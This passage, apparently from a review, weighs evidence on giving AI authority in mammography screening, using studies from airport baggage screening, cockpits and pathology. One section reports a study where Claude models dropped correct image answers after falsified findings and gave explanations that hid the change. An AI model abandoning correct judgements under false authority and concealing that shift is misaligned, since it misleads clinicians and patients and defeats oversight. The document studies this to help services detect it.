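There is less evidence on leaving radiologists out of some readings, and much of it comes from old examinations that people had already read. Yao and Chae describe the study by Moshina and colleagues behind the Norwegian proposal to send only high-risk scans to a radiologist. Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. They estimated that the proposal would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

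For 10,000 women with 60 such cancers, that is a loss of 1.6 cancers. If the 70% saving means that 7,000 examinations go unread, a radiologist who read them all with full attention would find one of the lost cancers in about every 4,300 examinations. If the AI's low scores made the radiologist miss half of these cancers, the rate would fall to one in about 8,600. A radiologist who read 5,000 of these examinations a year would then find one about every 20 months on average. It would be hard to stay alert for something so rare, and hard for a screening service to notice if the radiologist had stopped looking.

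This is the best argument for leaving low-risk images unread, because a human check that seldom works offers patients little protection. But the 2.7% is uncertain. It covers only cancers that radiologists had found, in one programme with one AI and one kind of imaging. It also leaves out any cancers that the AI would have flagged but the radiologists had missed, so the net loss could be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the threshold does not drift.

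The Spanish trial that left about two thirds of examinations unread is stronger evidence, because it tried the rule on women attending screening. Allegretto's main result was that the procedure found more cancers with less work. As in MASAI, though, a result for the whole procedure does not show how many cancers a radiologist would have found in the unread examinations. A service could estimate that by having radiologists read a random sample of them without knowing that the AI had cleared them. The sample would have to be large, because at the Norwegian rate 10,000 unread examinations would contain only two or three cancers of the kind that radiologists had found before.

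### When the AI itself defers

Deference may persist when an AI makes the decision instead of a radiologist. An AI agent, a model that can use other software while it works, may give up its own correct answer when another source contradicts it. The pilot study *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested this in August 2026 with four of Anthropic's Claude models.

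Each model first answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images from the images alone. The researchers then gave it a false finding and had it answer again. In one version, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call; in the other, it was a written statement that the researchers attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only the questions each model answered correctly the first time.

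| Model | Correct at first | Changed after false tool result | Changed after false statement from "radiologist" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5 almost always resisted the tool's claim but gave up 10 of its 13 correct answers when the claim appeared to come from a radiologist. Resisting one source evidently does not guarantee resisting another. If a screening service gave an agent both the mammogram and a colleague's opinion, the agent's verdict might be much less independent than it looked.

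The study cannot show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference. The tool result arrived as structured data after the model called the tool, while the statement arrived as ordinary text without a tool call. The models may have given more weight to text from the user. Sonnet 5 also did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false result in those. It changed its answer in three of the other eight. The study was also small (the researchers had planned to use 251 questions), and its questions came from general radiology rather than screening.

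Telling the models to check automated findings against the image seemed to help, but none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With this instruction, Haiku 4.5 gave up 50% of its correct answers instead of 83%, and Sonnet 5 gave up none.

The models almost never mentioned in their written explanations that the new finding conflicted with what they had seen. In one case Opus 5 first described a normal, dome-shaped diaphragm, but after the false statement it reported that the dome had flattened, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone who read only the final explanation would have seen a confident description of the image and no sign that the model had changed its answer. To detect such deference, a service would have to record the agent's answer before showing it any other opinion, then compare that answer with the final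 one.

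## Using evidence from baggage screening, aviation and other fields

Few mammography studies have tested the same AI as both an adviser and a decision-maker. Airport security researchers have made that comparison for software that looks for explosives in cabin bags, because airports already use it in both roles. They found that people and software together detected more explosives when the software made the decision than when it only advised. Whether a breast screening service should also let the software decide depends on how similar searching a bag is to recalling a patient for more tests.

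### Two ways to handle an airport alarm

Newer X-ray machines for cabin bags draw a coloured frame around anything that might be explosive. In some countries, a security officer (the screener) examines the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a further search, in which staff test it for traces of explosive or open it. In others, every bag with an alarm goes to further search automatically, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019). CASRA is a Swiss research centre that also supplies training software for screeners.

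When screeners judge alarms on screen, the software advises. When an alarm triggers an automatic search, the software decides, but only for bags with alarms. It can't clear a bag, because CASRA's researchers want screeners to keep examining every image for weapons and for bombs that the software missed. Automatic search matches the earlier rule under which every flag forces recall. It doesn't show what happens when a service hides unflagged images from its readers.

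*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two arrangements with each other and with no software, in two experiments with professional screeners from two international airports. Automatic search gave the best joint detection. It also produced slightly more false alarms than on-screen judgement, an increase the researchers considered acceptable for an airport. The increase elsewhere would depend on the machine. Machines of that generation raised alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags, and at 20% the extra searches would be a serious burden.

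A later experiment showed how much on-screen judgement can reduce detection. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners on simulated bags, with the software at one of three settings. The table describes these settings using figures from CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021).

| Setting | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were true | Compliance |
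|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Sensitive, but active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the sensitive setting, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires, battery and detonator of a complete bomb and are harder to recognise. They found 79% to 88% of complete bombs across the three settings.

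Suppose 100 bags contain bare explosives and the sensitive software flags 86 of them. Screeners would dismiss about 43 of those alarms. Even if they found all 14 explosives the software missed, they would send only 57 of the 100 bags to further search. The setting with fewer false alarms would flag 60, and all 60 would be searched further if nobody could dismiss the alarms. A weaker detector could therefore do as well as a stronger one if screeners could overrule only the stronger one.

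### Why screeners dismissed true alarms

Hügli and colleagues describe the dismissals as a strong cry-wolf effect, and CASRA points out that compliance closely followed the share of true alarms, but that match is weak evidence for such an effect. A perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would have had compliance of 30%, 50% and 30%, almost exactly what the researchers observed.

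Compliance also rises with the share of true alarms even if screeners' behaviour does not change. If they always accepted two thirds of true alarms and 11% of false ones, their compliance would rise from 28% to 39% as the share of true alarms rose from 30% to 50%. The observed rise to 48% suggests that they became more willing to accept alarms, but by less than the raw figures imply.

The dismissed true alarms are better evidence, but they could have another cause. Bare explosives often look like harmless organic material, so a screener could examine the framed area carefully and still see nothing suspicious. More experience with true alarms might not help that screener much.

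Scepticism also helped screeners clear most of the sensitive software's false alarms, and their own false-alarm rate was about the same as with the other settings. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random.

Random acceptance may be closer to what happened in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021). Participants looked for a knife in X-ray images with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared several statistical models, and the least efficient one, in which a person defers to the aid half the time, fitted best. For example, suppose a person alone would find 82% of knives with a false-alarm rate of 18%, and the aid would find 93% with a false-alarm rate of 7%. By deferring half the time, the person would find 87.5% with a false-alarm rate of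 12.5%, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the aid.

Hügli's screeners can't have followed the same model, because deferring on half of all images would have made their compliance at least 50%. Professional screeners may trust their own judgment more than other participants do, or they may have noticed that most alarms were false. Either way, the rate of deference measured with one aid and one group is a poor predictor of the rate with another aid or group.

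CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of alarms are true, screeners should have clear instructions to send every bag with an alarm to further search, or the machine can send the bags itself. CASRA considers this practical if about 5% of bags have alarms, but impractical at 20%. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, is a co-author of all the airport experiments on explosives described here, so they support one another less than experiments by separate groups would.

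### Marks in the wrong place

An alarm can do harm even when the screener rightly dismisses it. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each of 534 images for bombs, guns and knives. Simulated software searched only for explosives and correctly flagged 48 of the 64 bombs.

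The software also raised 32 false alarms, which were placed differently for three randomly assigned groups. In one group, all 32 fell on harmless bags. In another, all 32 fell on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame. The third group had 16 of each kind. Screeners' detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower when some of the false alarms fell on bags with weapons. Detection of guns, which are easier to recognise, did not clearly differ between the group whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags and the group whose false alarms all fell on bags with weapons.

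The researchers suggest that a misplaced frame makes screeners stop searching too early, but some of the results don't fit this explanation well. Response times did not differ among the groups, and the harm did not increase with the number of misplaced frames. Half of the knives had a misplaced frame in the group with only misplaced alarms, compared with a quarter in the mixed group. If the frames affected only the images they appeared on, the mixed group should have lost about half as many knives, but it did at least as badly.

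Huegli and colleagues reasonably suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced alarms learned to look for a weapon whenever an alarm seemed wrong. Screeners in the mixed group couldn't rely on that lesson. But the mixed group also found fewer guns than the group with only harmless-bag alarms, so it may have included weaker screeners. Comparing how often screeners in each group found knives with and without a misplaced frame would be a more direct test.

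An automatic search avoids the problem, because staff who open the bag to look for explosives are likely to find the knife as well. This is a good reason to give the software authority at an airport, and it doesn't depend on the software's accuracy.

### A subway simulation with hidden bags

Zhou's subway simulation used "automated decision" differently, to mean hiding the bags that the software judged safe. The results for that setting concern only trust.

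Zhou recruited only 21 students and analysed 18, six at each of three levels of software reliability. A forbidden item appeared in 30% of the bags. Zhou explains only one of the three exclusions, saying that the student was less accurate than the software. Excluding someone for that reason is a mistake, because doing worse than the software is one of the outcomes that a study of how people use advice should measure.

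With only "danger" and "safe" messages, the students' d′ was about 70% higher than the software's when the software was right 70% of the time, and 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. With a four-level message and the most reliable software, the students' d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. More detailed advice evidently isn't always better, although six people per group is too few to determine which display to use.

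The students with the most reliable software gave the hidden-bag setting the highest trust ratings, but only their ratings of its reliability differed significantly among the displays. With Zhou's settings, this software would hide 66 of every 100 bags, including three that contain a forbidden item, or a tenth of all the forbidden items. The students' willingness to delegate is therefore weak evidence of whether delegation would be safe.

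### Cockpits and automation failures

The cockpit experiments behind the term "automation bias" give a clearer measure of omission errors because participants had a reliable way to check the aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a usually reliable computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. These students missed 40% of the events that the computer failed to announce, while students without the computer missed 3% of them. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted the gauges and their training.

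A mammogram has no equivalent of those gauges. A student who missed an event had failed to read or believe a correct instrument, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may have searched properly and seen nothing. The cockpit result shows that people can neglect good evidence when an aid gives no alert, but the size of the effect depends on how easy the evidence was to read. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) found a similar weakness in professional baggage screeners, who missed most of the explosives that the software did not flag (*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*).

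According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...*, an aid stops helping people when its reliability falls below about 75%, but they may continue to depend on it. The Nottingham mammogram readers may have done the same, since their AI was right on only 32 of the 60 cases.

In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined how giving automation more authority affects the people using it. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, however, people using the more automated systems performed worse and understood less of what was happening.

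The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In mammography, this is roughly the difference between marking a suspicious spot and recommending recall. The airport results are compatible with the meta-analysis, because the software there only added searches. Screeners still examined the bags it had passed, so they had a chance to catch what it missed.

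### Comparing the source with a screening service

Before using a result from another field, a service should write down what the machine could do to flagged and to unflagged images in the original study. "Automated decision" had opposite effects in the airport and subway experiments, so the term alone doesn't predict the effect. The service should then compare the two settings on the conditions that affect people's behaviour or the value of a check, as the table does for airport bags and mammograms.

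| Condition | Airport bags | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | About 8% to 9% with explosives in the 2020 experiment; 1% to 2% at checkpoints, nearly all simulated | About 0.6%, or 0.9% in recent English screening |
| Share of alarms that are true | 30% to 50% in the 2020 experiment | 17% for the Danish AI at its higher cut-off |
| Time per image | Often a limit of 15 seconds | About 25 to 35 seconds in the eye-tracking studies |
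| Cost of checking an alarm | A trace test or opening the bag | A clinic visit with more images and perhaps a biopsy |
| Feedback | Frequent, on simulated threats | Delayed after a recall; months or years after a miss, if it comes |
| Definitive next test | Usually, once staff open the bag | Often, but the clinic may not find an early cancer |
| Harm from a false alarm | A delay | Anxiety and perhaps a biopsy |

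The prevalence in the 2020 experiment can be calculated from the software's settings and the share of alarms that were true. At a checkpoint, where only 1% to 2% of bags contain a simulated explosive, about 4% to 8% of the same sensitive software's alarms would be correct. Real checkpoints may therefore produce a stronger cry-wolf effect than the experiment did. The experiment's prevalence does not closely match that of an airport or a screening service.

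Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. In their ordinary work, mammogram readers get no comparable feedback about cancers that the AI missed. An airport study could therefore underestimate how long a reader's mistaken trust in the AI would last.

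For each difference, the service should ask which way it would push the result, and then look for a mammography study that can confirm or contradict the answer. If the result concerns forced checks, it also needs a calculation of costs. Let *q* be the share of dismissed flags that would turn out to be real targets. Forcing a check on every dismissed flag is worthwhile if

benefit of one extra detection / harm of one unnecessary check > (1 − q) / q

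At an airport, the benefit of finding a bomb so far outweighs the harm of opening a harmless bag that almost any value of q passes this test. In practice, the number of staff and the length of the queue limit how many bags can be opened.

### From the bag search to the recall

In the London arbitration study of mammography, arbitrators rejected 93 correct AI recalls and 2,307 false ones, so q, the share of rejected recalls that were correct, was 3.9%. Forced recall would have brought about 25 healthy women to the clinic for each extra woman with cancer, which is the ratio (1 − q)/q. By comparison, ordinary double reading in the Danish data recalled about 3.5 healthy women for each cancer it found.

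The estimate of 25 false recalls for each cancer found earlier is probably too low. In 36 of the 84 rejected cancers whose position was known, the AI had marked only the wrong place. If the clinic had missed cancers like these, the number would have been about 44. Some people might still accept 25 or even 44 false recalls to find one cancer earlier, but that is a judgement about women's welfare that we can't draw from the airport experiments.

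The detection result applies to mammography, because mammogram readers also dismiss some true flags, but the airport recommendation does not. CASRA's rule covers any system whose alarms are true less than half the time, which includes the Danish AI and probably most mammography AI at screening prevalence. A service that applied the rule literally would recall every woman the AI flagged. CASRA considers an alarm rate of 5% manageable for bags, but that is nearly twice the overall Danish recall rate of 2.7%.

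Having another person review each flag imposes a burden closer to that of a bag search. GEMINI used this approach, and the extra review led to four women without cancer being recalled for each additional cancer found. But a bag search works so well because it provides new evidence, whereas a reviewer usually has the same mammogram that earlier readers already passed. The London arbitrators also had this problem.

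The readers' frequent rejection of correct marks could be a cry-wolf effect, but they may have been unable to see the cancers. The airport finding is plausible in mammography but needs a proper test. Researchers could show readers the same cancers with the same correct marks and randomise only the number of false marks on other women's images. If readers who saw more false marks rejected more of the correct ones, the cause would be their experience with the AI and not the difficulty of the images.

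False alarms don't always make people less careful. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, reported in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, people could gather more information after each message from an alarm system. When the risk was high, a system prone to false alarms made them re-check more often, both after alarms and after silence. Mammogram readers know that a missed cancer is serious, so they might react the same way if checking is easy, though they might not under heavy time pressure.

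### Misplaced marks, omissions and rare targets

The mammography evidence on misplaced marks is mixed. Huegli and colleagues put a mark for one kind of target on an image with another kind, and neither Kunar and colleagues nor Alberdi and colleagues tested exactly that. A comparable mammography study would use an AI that marked a harmless calcification in a breast with a faint mass elsewhere. Forced recall would protect the woman only if the clinic examined the whole breast, since staff who investigated only the marked spot could miss the mass too.

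Mammography studies give reasonable support to the cockpit finding that people make more omission errors when they have an automated aid, but the size of the effect varies too much to apply the cockpit figure to screening. The students' miss rate for events the aid did not announce was 37 percentage points higher with the aid than without it, while sensitivity on unmarked cancers fell by 7 to 32 points in the mammography studies. A service that needs a number for planning should use a mammography study with an AI and a case mix like its own.

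Low prevalence will probably make omission errors worse, though researchers disagree about how. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work in which people's ability to detect malicious emails declined logarithmically as the emails became rarer. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of prevalence reduces detection by about the same amount. Prevalence would have to halve more than five times to fall from 24%, the share of bags with a target in the 2025 airport experiment, to 0.6%.

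The article on projected threats attributes the effect in baggage screening to a shift in the decision criterion. If so, the loss would come with fewer false alarms. But in the baggage experiments with the 93%-reliable aid, performance was similar when prevalence varied. Laboratory studies can rarely resolve this at the prevalence found in screening, because at six targets per 1,000 images, a set of 534 would contain only about three.

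Training conditions may also matter. The same article on intrusion detection describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people learned to judge alarms from a set where either 52% or 12% were true. Both groups then judged a set where 32% were true. Those who had trained with more true alarms correctly identified more of the true alarms and mistook fewer false ones for true, so they were better at telling the two apart. Practice on lists with many cancers might also help mammogram readers, but the experiment used computer alarms, not images, and readers would then have to return to lists where cancer is rare.

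In MASAI, giving the AI some authority raised sensitivity and reduced reading work, much like the routine benefit in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. No screening trial has done a comparable test of the loss of performance when automation fails. Failures will happen in service, as the computer fault in GEMINI showed. Readers who have relied on an AI for years may search less thoroughly without it, or may just be slower. A service could test this by having its readers judge the same set of old mammograms without AI before it introduces the system and again a year or two later, and comparing them with a similar group of readers who have never used AI. A live comparison would take far longer, because each reader sees so few cancers in a year.

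## Allowing for case difficulty

An AI role that works well on average may still work badly on the hardest images. Images can be hard in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy. An image is hard for people if many readers get it wrong without help. It is hard for the AI if the software gives the wrong output, even if the answer is obvious to a radiologist. A mark can also be hard to check if a reader who looks straight at the marked spot still can't tell whether the AI is right.

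An image may be hard for the radiologist to read, hard for the AI to read, or marked by the AI in a way that is hard to check, and these difficulties often occur separately. An AI may wrongly mark a large benign calcification that a radiologist can dismiss at a glance. A faint mass behind dense tissue may be hard in all three ways. Researchers can use unaided reads to identify the images that are hard for people, and the AI's output on images with known diagnoses to identify those that are hard for the software. To find out which marks are hard to check, they have to count how often readers reject true marks and accept false ones.

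### When people and the AI miss the same cancers

Suppose an AI flags 85 of 100 cancers, and a reader working alone finds 64, matching the sensitivity of the Danish first readers. The table shows two ways those totals could arise. In the first, a cancer's difficulty for the AI is unrelated to its difficulty for the reader. In the second, the reader would find only three of the 15 cancers the AI misses. Both sets of figures are invented.

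| Who would find the cancer alone | Unrelated failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 54 | 61 |
| Only the AI | 31 | 24 |
| Only the reader | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 12 |

Forced recall helps catch cancers that only the AI would find, because a reader who can overrule the AI will dismiss some of its correct marks. Having a reader check the unflagged images helps catch cancers that only the reader would find, provided the reader doesn't defer to the AI. Cancers that neither this reader nor this AI would find will be missed however authority is divided between them.

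If the AI and the reader tend to miss the same cancers, there is therefore less reason to have a reader check unflagged images. Hiding those images from the reader would mean missing ten more cancers if the two failed independently, but only three more if their failures overlapped. Overlap also limits the harm from deferring to the AI, because the reader would have missed some of those cancers anyway.

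Evidence from mammography suggests that cancers that are hard for one reader or program to detect are often hard for others too. In the 2004 CAD study, unaided readers recalled 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. The Strasbourg experiment by Sossavi and colleagues gives a rougher indication. Its radiologists missed about 16% of cancers when they read first. If second readers had missed cancers at the same rate, independently of the first reader, they would have missed about eight of the 52 that a first reader had overlooked. They actually missed 32, though some of that excess may be deference, because they could see that nobody had drawn a box.

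The cancers that AI misses only partly overlap with those that human readers miss. In Strasbourg, each of 15 cancers was missed by at least one of the five human first readers, including four of the seven that appeared only as an asymmetry, a patch denser in one breast than in the other. Sossavi and colleagues list eight cancers that the AI missed, seven of them masses and none an asymmetry. The comparison is unreliable, since five readers have more chances to miss a cancer than one AI, and the AI's reported sensitivity implies about 15 misses, not eight. But the paper also cites a study by van Winkel and colleagues in which AI tended to overlook very small lesions without calcifications, while people more often missed larger, calcified tumours.

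### Bombs in trays and bombs in bags

The clearest experiment on difficulty is a 2022 airport security study by Huegli and colleagues. It tested screening for bombs built into notebook computers and other electrical devices, such as kettles and conference speakerphones. Many airports make passengers take such devices out of their bags, because the clutter of a packed bag makes them harder to inspect. The researchers randomly assigned professional screeners to three groups and analysed results from 98 of them. The first group saw the devices in separate trays and had no software to help. The second also saw them in trays, but had software that drew a red frame around possible explosives. The third had the same software, but saw the devices inside packed bags.

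Each screener judged 384 images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, and the aid framed 12 of them. It also framed 34 of the 336 images that contained no bomb, gun or knife. The screeners knew the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and had practised using it on 56 images, with feedback.

| Screener's response with the aid | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---:|---:|
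| Accepted a true alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Missed a bomb without an alarm | 60% | 82% |
| Accepted a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Passed a harmless image without an alarm | 91% | 97% |

Difficulty lowered compliance and raised reliance. Screeners with the harder images agreed with the aid less when it gave an alarm and more when it gave none. Huegli and colleagues describe a stronger cry-wolf effect in the first case and more omission errors in the second.

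A simpler account covers both. People who need more evidence before sending a bag to further search will reject more alarms and pass more images without alarms, even if they ignore the aid entirely. On images with alarms, the rates in the table give a d′ of 1.33 for trays and 1.30 for bags. The screeners with bags were therefore about as good at telling true alarms from false ones, but less willing to act on either. Clutter may hide the suspicious features of a harmless device as well as those of a bomb. (The d′ values are approximate, as they come from group averages, and the difference in accepted false alarms was not statistically significant.)

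However, the screeners did not become stricter about everything. They were good at finding guns in both settings and found slightly more knives when the devices were inside bags. The difficulty of an image can evidently depend on the target.

### Deference or inability

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the bombs without alarms because they relied on the aid too much. The group without software provides a test of that claim for trays. The paper shows this group's detection rate only in a graph, but reports that the aided group with trays did better, finding about 53.5% of all bombs. Unaided screeners therefore missed at least 46.5%. If the bombs without alarms were no harder to detect than the rest, overreliance can explain at most 13.5 percentage points of the 60% miss rate for those bombs.

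That limit may be too low, because the unaided group also sent only about half as many harmless images to further search as the aided group did. If the unaided screeners had been as ready to send images, they would have found more bombs, though at most about 65% of them under the two-curve model behind d′. That would raise the limit on deference to 25 points. On either calculation, inability explains more of the misses than deference does.

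The false alarms also count against the idea that a missing frame simply reassured screeners. Screeners with the aid sent 9% of the unframed harmless images, while the unaided group sent roughly 5% of all harmless images. If a missing frame had reassured the aided screeners, they should have sent fewer than the unaided group. They could still have searched the unframed images less thoroughly, since their greater readiness to send images should have led them to catch more bombs than they did.

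No group examined the bags without the aid, so the split between deference and inability is unknown, and inability could account for almost all of the 82%. Both miss rates also depend on only four bombs per group, two in notebooks and two in other devices. Across the two aided groups, screeners missed 83% of the unframed bombs in notebooks and 60% of those in other devices, a gap as large as the one between bags and trays. Choosing four different bombs might have changed the result considerably.

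Asking the screeners how much they trusted the aid would not have helped, because their answers to a 12-item trust questionnaire did not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance.

### Which role gains more on hard images

The 2022 experiment tested only on-screen judgement, but its rates can be used to estimate what would have happened if every alarm had led to further search. The estimate assumes that the search always finds a bomb and that screeners read images without alarms as before. With the aid catching 75% of bombs, on-screen judgement finds:

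trays: 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.535

bags: 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.390

If every alarm leads to a search, the acceptance rates of 0.58 and 0.46 both become 1. The same assumption gives the false-alarm rates from the 34 false alarms on 336 harmless images.

| Rule | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags | Harmless images searched, trays | Harmless images searched, bags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
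| Screener judges alarms on screen | 53.5% | 39.0% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Every alarm leads to a search | 85.0% | 79.5% | 18.2% | 12.8% |

In the first row, joint detection is 21.5 and 36 points below the aid's 75%, fairly close to the gaps of about 25 and 35 points that Huegli and colleagues report. They also report that searches of harmless images fell by half when the devices were inside bags, a smaller drop than the one calculated here.

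Taking the decision away from screeners raises detection by 31.5 points for trays and 40.5 for bags. It also adds about nine needless searches per 100 harmless images in both settings. With the experiment's mix of images, there would be about six needless searches for each additional bomb detected in trays and five for each one in bags. At a real checkpoint, where bombs are far rarer, both numbers would be much higher. The comparison of roles in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* supports Huegli and colleagues' recommendation to send every alarm to further search.

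The larger gain for bags depends on the assumption that the aid works as well on bags as on trays. The researchers placed the frames by hand and gave the aid a 75% hit rate in both settings, so the harder images were harder for people but not for the aid. A real detector might also do worse on a packed bag. If *a* is the share of bombs in bags that the aid flags, forced search gains 0.54*a*, because screeners dismiss 54% of the true alarms. This is less than the gain for trays once *a* is below about 58%. Giving the AI authority is most useful on images that are hard for people and easy for the AI, and a service can't assume that its difficult images are easy for the AI.

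In mammography, the gain from forced recall also depends on the clinic, which may miss a very small cancer. If the clinic finds only half of the cancers that readers would have dismissed, the gain is halved, but the same number of healthy women are recalled.

### Signs that readers drop

In the mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers withdrew 168 flags once they had the AI, and 161 of these were in the weakest category of suspicion that readers flagged. They almost never withdrew a flag for a strong suspicion. The study also recorded which signs each reader saw. The table combines the two reading positions for the four most common signs, and an image can show more than one. Architectural distortion means breast tissue pulled out of its normal pattern.

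| Sign | Flags withdrawn | Withdrawn flags on women with cancer | Wrongly withdrawn, as a share of all flags with the sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass | 73 of 518 (14%) | 29 (40%) | 5.6% |
| Calcification | 17 of 215 (8%) | 12 (71%) | 5.6% |
| Architectural distortion | 46 of 202 (23%) | 10 (22%) | 5.0% |
| Asymmetry | 34 of 166 (20%) | 4 (12%) | 2.4% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' counts do not support their claim that wrong AI output made readers withdraw flags for distortions and asymmetries more often than for calcifications. Readers did withdraw more flags for distortion and asymmetry, but most of those women were healthy, so the AI had usually helped. Readers seldom withdrew a flag for calcification, but when they did, the woman usually had cancer. Masses accounted for the largest number of wrongly withdrawn flags.

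These counts need some caution. The breakdown covers only about two thirds of the flags that the second reader withdrew, and the paper doesn't give the number of flagged cancers with each sign, which we would need to calculate the share whose flags were wrongly withdrawn. Size also seems to have mattered. With the AI, the readers found 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 mm, but only six fewer larger ones.

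Masses were also hard to check in Strasbourg. Second readers there corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications and 46% on small ones, but only 21% on benign masses. The correct AI marks they dismissed were mostly on small masses or faint asymmetries, and none was on a classic cluster of calcifications. Readers thus accepted too many false masses and rejected some true ones. A service that saw only one of these errors might conclude that its readers trusted the AI too much or too little. If the problem is that the marks are hard to check, changing readers' general level of trust would reduce one error and increase the other. Better evidence about the marked spot, such as an earlier mammogram, could reduce both, but the readers in both studies had no earlier mammograms.

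### Less time to check

Time pressure can make an image too difficult for a reader who could otherwise judge it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. Participants uncovered the image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it they searched. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a threat.

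Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0, so participants became worse at finding threats and had to be more suspicious before they reported one. Some of the extra misses may have come from people who ran out of time, because the researchers counted a missing answer as "no threat".

Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the shorter time limit made people depend more on the aid. But their aid missed only two of the 60 threats each participant saw with it, far too few to reveal a change in omission errors. The aid also performed slightly worse than participants did without it (85% against 88.3%), so they had little reason to depend on it. The paper cites earlier experiments with stricter limits and more reliable aids in which time pressure did increase dependence.

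In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure drew experts' estimates closer to the AI's without overturning more correct ones. The scoring may explain why these two measures can differ. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test. An expert who moves from 60% to 45% under the AI's influence has deferred quite a lot without crossing that line, but a move from 27% to 23% crosses it. The count of overturned answers therefore mostly reflects the cases near the threshold. In screening, these would be the images that a reader is only just inclined to recall, much like the weak suspicions that readers dropped in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues.

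### Questions on which the AI was unsure

If an AI could flag the images it was likely to get wrong, a service could send those to people and let the AI decide the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on text instead of images in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave a small language model (GPT-5-mini) and paid volunteers without special expertise 1,586 questions on subjects from science to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the volunteers' majority answer was right on 49.9%.

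The model and the volunteers often got the same questions wrong. Only 8.9% of the questions were ones that the model got wrong and most volunteers got right. It follows from these figures that the volunteers were right on about 60% of the questions that the model answered correctly, but on only 29% of those it got wrong. A perfect method of choosing between the model's answers and the volunteers' could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy, and the best method based on confidence added 0.4 points.

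For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers also showed volunteers its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. When the model's main answer was wrong, 61% of the responses still adopted one of its suggestions. That figure alone doesn't show severe automation bias, because most of those volunteers would have been wrong anyway. People answered only 19.3% of these questions correctly without help, and 24.6% with the suggestions. About a fifth of the responses that adopted a suggestion were correct, presumably because the model's second answer was right.

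The suggestions helped much more when the model was right, raising accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Xu and colleagues call the difference overreliance. It could equally mean that people without the necessary knowledge can't correct a wrong answer, whether or not they trust it. Overreliance is a better fit for some questions, including 15 where neither suggestion was correct and most volunteers chose a wrong answer, although most people without help had been right. Several of these were tedious to work through, such as long logical expressions, and people may have accepted a suggested answer to avoid the work. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by telling people what to look for in a long text.

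The volunteers were not experts and the tasks were not visual, so the percentages don't apply to radiologists, but the AI's own confidence is probably hard to use in screening too. On the questions about deceptive behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When a mammography AI misses a cancer, it gives the image a low score, as it does for thousands of healthy women, so triage by score sends few of these cancers to a second reader. Breast density might be a better guide to those misses, because a service can measure it separately from the cancer score. In a study by Woo and colleagues, cited by Sossavi and colleagues, the cancers that an AI missed were mainly small tumours hidden by dense tissue, and experts could still flag some of them on review.

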